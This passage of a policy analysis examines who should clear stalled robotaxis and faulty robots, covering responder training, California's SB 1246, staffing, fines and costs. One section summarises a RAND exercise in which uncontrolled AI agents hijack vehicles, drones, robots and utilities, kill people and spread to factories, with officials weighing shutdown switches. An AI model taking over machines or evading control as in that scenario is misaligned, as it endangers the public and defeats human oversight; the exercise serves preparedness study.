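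This is much cheaper than hiring hundreds of agents who would usually be idle, but it relies on the car's judgement. Philip Koopman warned in The Star that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" and is then prone to overconfidence. So it would make sense to let cars pass a dark traffic light without waiting for a reply, but not to let them drive past smoke, hoses or flashing lights.

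### Training for police and fire crews

Waymo had trained more than 15,000 first responders from over 75 agencies by December 2024 (Waymo, 2024). It now says it has trained more than 35,000 people and 150 agencies in person. It also developed an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which takes 30 minutes or less and ends with a short quiz (GHSA, 2025). A police department with 2,000 officers could put them all through the course in at most 1,000 staff hours.

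Training seems to help. The Texas Tribune reported that Austin had trained its responders before the March shooting, when an officer quickly moved the Waymo car that was blocking an ambulance. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas transport safety group, said police had no system for doing this four years earlier. By March 2026, San Antonio's police and fire departments had also received training and quick-reference guidance, but Dallas was still working out its procedures.

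The deputy at the Dallas explosion took longer to move a Waymo car, but he worked for the county rather than the city, and the remote assistant caused much of the delay. The comparison with Austin is therefore only weak evidence that training helps.

Waymo's training also covers only Waymo's cars. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so an officer who has learned to drive a stuck Waymo away can't do the same with a Zoox. Departments would do better to teach what all makes have in common and let dispatchers read out the instructions for a particular model. In another half-hour, ordinary officers could learn the basics about humanoids, such as how far back to stand and where to look for a stop button.

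A June version of a California robotaxi bill would have the state's police training commission create a voluntary course, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Police departments in cities about to get their first robotaxis may not see the need for the course, so the state should make it compulsory there.

### Who should clear the machines?

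Three arrangements are possible, and each suits a different part of the job.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary police and fire crews | They are usually the first to arrive | Every car they move takes them away from other emergencies |
| A specialist national team | It can learn from incidents across the country | It may be hours away |
| Recovery crews paid for by the operator | They have the right tools and know the machines | The operator may be slow, overloaded or bankrupt |

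A national team would arrive too late to help with most traffic jams caused by stalled cars. It would be more useful when attackers have taken over a fleet, or when a machine is so unfamiliar that local police don't know how to approach it. Its engineers could start advising by video within minutes, while the rest of the team travelled.

Operators' crews are the best choice for handling large numbers of cars. Waymo already has a roadside team, which it says will reach passengers "within a few minutes" if their car can't continue (Waymo). The team may do so on an ordinary day, but it was much slower during the blackout.

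Until recently, California didn't require robotaxi companies to send anyone to crashed or stuck cars. This could leave local emergency crews to deal with them (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a robotaxi bill, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026 (SFCTA, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). From 2028, companies will have to provide more support, and local authorities will be able to fine them up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026).

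An early version of the bill would have required at least one remote worker for every three cars and a technician at the scene within ten minutes, regardless of location or traffic (Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*). The May version would have required one remote worker for every five cars. Companies would have had five minutes to remove a car that could still drive and 30 minutes to remove one that needed a tow truck or field staff.

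California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) called a fixed arrival time unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable. The surge example supports this objection, since a company with plenty of crews could still miss the limit when the roads are blocked. But a company with no deadline has less reason to hire enough crews. A fairer rule would set a deadline for sending a crew and a target for average arrival times.

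The case for a one-to-five ratio rests partly on research by Bogg and Birrell, which the committee cites. They found that one person can supervise five to seven automated vehicles effectively and cope with up to nine for short periods. With only three, supervisors started to mistake normal driving for a problem.

However, the research tested people who watched vehicles continuously, while Waymo's agents answer requests from cars that need help. At one agent for every five cars, a fleet of 3,000 cars, all on the road at once, would need 600 agents instead of about 70, and most would have little to do. Reason Foundation suggests counting the requests cars make per hour or per mile, which is a better guide to normal staffing.

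A later version was better because it dealt directly with what went wrong in the blackout. According to CalMatters, it required enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and required local technicians to be sent immediately after a crash or a request from emergency services.

SEIU California, a labour union, sponsored the bill (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*). Unions have an interest in rules that make companies hire more people, and the companies have an interest in opposing them.

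The fines are too small to pay for much. If all 64 cars that needed retrieving in the blackout had each drawn the maximum fine, the total would have been $640,000. Keeping 25 two-person crews on duty around the clock, at $50 an hour per person, would cost:

25 × 2 × $50 × 8,760 hours ≈ $22 million a year

A company that cared only about money would pay the fines. The threat of losing its permit or having to shrink its fleet gives it a much stronger reason to hire crews. The 30-minute threshold is also too long, because a car could block an ambulance for 29 minutes without a fine.

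The best arrangement combines all three. Police and firefighters should move a car when it blocks them and they can do so quickly. The operator's crews should clear the rest, in an order that a city official sets, because the company may otherwise start with cars carrying paying passengers. A small national team should advise on unusual cases and help find the cause.

### Investigators, bomb squads and radiological teams

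The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has about 400 staff and a budget of around $140 million a year. It controls its investigations but lets manufacturers send engineers, though not lawyers, to help. A response body could do the same to get expert help without letting a company investigate itself. But the NTSB usually arrives after the danger has passed, often takes more than a year to finish a report and can only recommend changes.

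Bomb squads are closer to what cities need during an emergency. The United States has more than 400, and their technicians all train at one FBI school in Alabama, so technicians from different cities can work together. The squads also have remote-controlled robots that could approach a thrashing humanoid and press its stop button.

A bomb squad deals with one device at a time and often closes a large area to do it, which would make a traffic jam worse. Its technicians know explosives better than software. They may also be quick to destroy a suspicious object, but investigators would want a faulty robot intact.

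Many members of the US Department of Energy's radiological teams have other jobs at national laboratories or nuclear sites and respond when needed, so the department can call on rare expertise without paying people to wait. Local crews can also send their readings to scientists elsewhere for interpretation. Robot specialists could work the same way, but the government would have more trouble recruiting them. Its own laboratories employ many of the leading experts on nuclear materials, while most experts on a particular humanoid robot work for its manufacturer.

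The American system for oil spills fits stalled fleets better than any of these models. After the Exxon Valdez disaster in 1989, Congress required companies that ship oil to have a response plan and to arrange in advance for private crews and equipment. A government official directs the clean-up of a major spill. The company responsible generally pays, up to a limit that doesn't apply in cases such as gross negligence, and a fund financed largely by a tax on oil covers other costs. The law also provides for unannounced drills. The main difference is that a spill response can take days to build up, while stalled vehicles blocking an ambulance have to be moved much sooner.

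### Exercises and proposals

In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND began running an exercise to test how senior American officials might respond if AI agents took over machines on a large scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this "robot insurgency" exercise. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the president's top national security advisers.

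The exercise began with a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they favoured a military response, but if an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's help to contain it. They therefore looked for measures useful in either case, such as isolating data centres and having plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

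In all four sessions, the players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government could do it. The government would need to know which machines were in use and get help from their makers, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case attackers had taken over the software. In one session, players pointed out that normal communications would probably be compromised too, so responders would need a separate channel.

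Players in two sessions discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others warned that people would wreck systems needed for the recovery.

These results show what informed people think the government lacks, but not whether the proposed measures would work. RAND wrote the scenario, and current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, with analysts filling the rest. The exercise was also set at White House level, so participants didn't have to handle practical tasks such as finding a tow truck or deciding which street to clear first. A city-level version with real dispatchers would be a useful next step. RAND's list of what was missing does support creating a register of machines and a backup way to contact their makers, both of which would be cheap.

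Perlo and colleagues mainly want governments to require safety tests and certification before machines reach the public, with stricter tests for a driverless limousine than for a toy. According to Perlo and colleagues, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that the risk depends on a robot's abilities and where it works.

Each machine would come with a document explaining how the maker trained it, where it is meant to work and what safety measures it has. A "black box" would record what its sensors detected and, if possible, its reasoning in the minutes before an accident. Hackers could try to steal these recordings. The researchers also want clearer rules on who is liable when a fully autonomous machine injures someone.

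These proposals don't include a response team, but they would help one. Responders could use the document to find out what an unfamiliar robot can do, and a laboratory could start by examining the black box. If the law named one company as responsible for each machine, officials would know which company to contact and bill.

The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 recommended adding AI to the country's incident-response standards and to the kits that response teams carry. This recommendation dealt mainly with cybersecurity, so those teams would be better prepared to examine a hacked server than to remove a faulty humanoid robot from a shop. They would still be useful if attackers took over a fleet of machines, because local police couldn't trace the attack.

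### Who should pay?

Mass failures are too rare to justify keeping every recovery crew on duty full-time. If a city needed all 25 crews only twice a year, the $22 million annual cost would come to $11 million per use. A company could keep a few crews on duty and pay towing firms to keep the rest on call. Several operators could share the same crews, although a power cut might strand all their cars at once.

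The objection is weaker against a small national team. Suppose it had 40 people and cost $250,000 per person a year, including equipment, for a total of $10 million. Waymo provides about 26 million paid trips a year. Even if it paid the whole bill itself, the cost would be:

$10 million ÷ 26 million trips ≈ 38 cents a trip

Between emergencies, the team could train police, run drills and examine machines after smaller accidents.

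Another objection is that public rescue subsidises private companies. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, testified that city crews had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Local News Matters points out that the cost is hard to measure. Billing for staff time wouldn't recover much. The city's calls to Waymo's hotline during the blackout totalled 2.6 hours, or $260 at $100 an hour. The more serious problem is that dispatchers and fire crews couldn't attend to other emergencies in the meantime.

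A yearly fee for each robotaxi would work better than a bill for each rescue, because it would pay for training and spare capacity before anything went wrong. Cities could also charge each time their crews had to move a car, which would reward companies whose cars rarely got stuck. The yearly fee should be modest, because robotaxis also save the public money when they prevent crashes that would have needed an ambulance, and nobody seems to have worked out whether they create more work for emergency services than they save.

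The hardest problem is that manufacturers have most of the expertise. A government engineer would struggle to diagnose a new humanoid without help from its maker, which has an interest in what the diagnosis finds. The NTSB deals with part of this problem by having the company's engineers work under an independent investigator. A response body could also hire engineers for two or three years at a time from companies that don't make the machine in question. They would still need the maker's data, so regulators should require the maker to hand it over as a condition of the permit.

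Drills are the best way to find out whether any of this works. SFMTA asked for discussion-based exercises and, where cities want them, exercises on real roads. It also noted that companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit decision, which is a good reason to make drills a condition of the permit. According to SFCTA, San Francisco and neighbouring Contra Costa County have a federal grant they can use to develop joint plans.

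A realistic drill would put 20 disabled cars, several with flat batteries, on busy streets and time how long the company's crews take to clear them. If each car took 45 minutes when the company's plan assumed 15, the regulator could require more crews or allow fewer cars.
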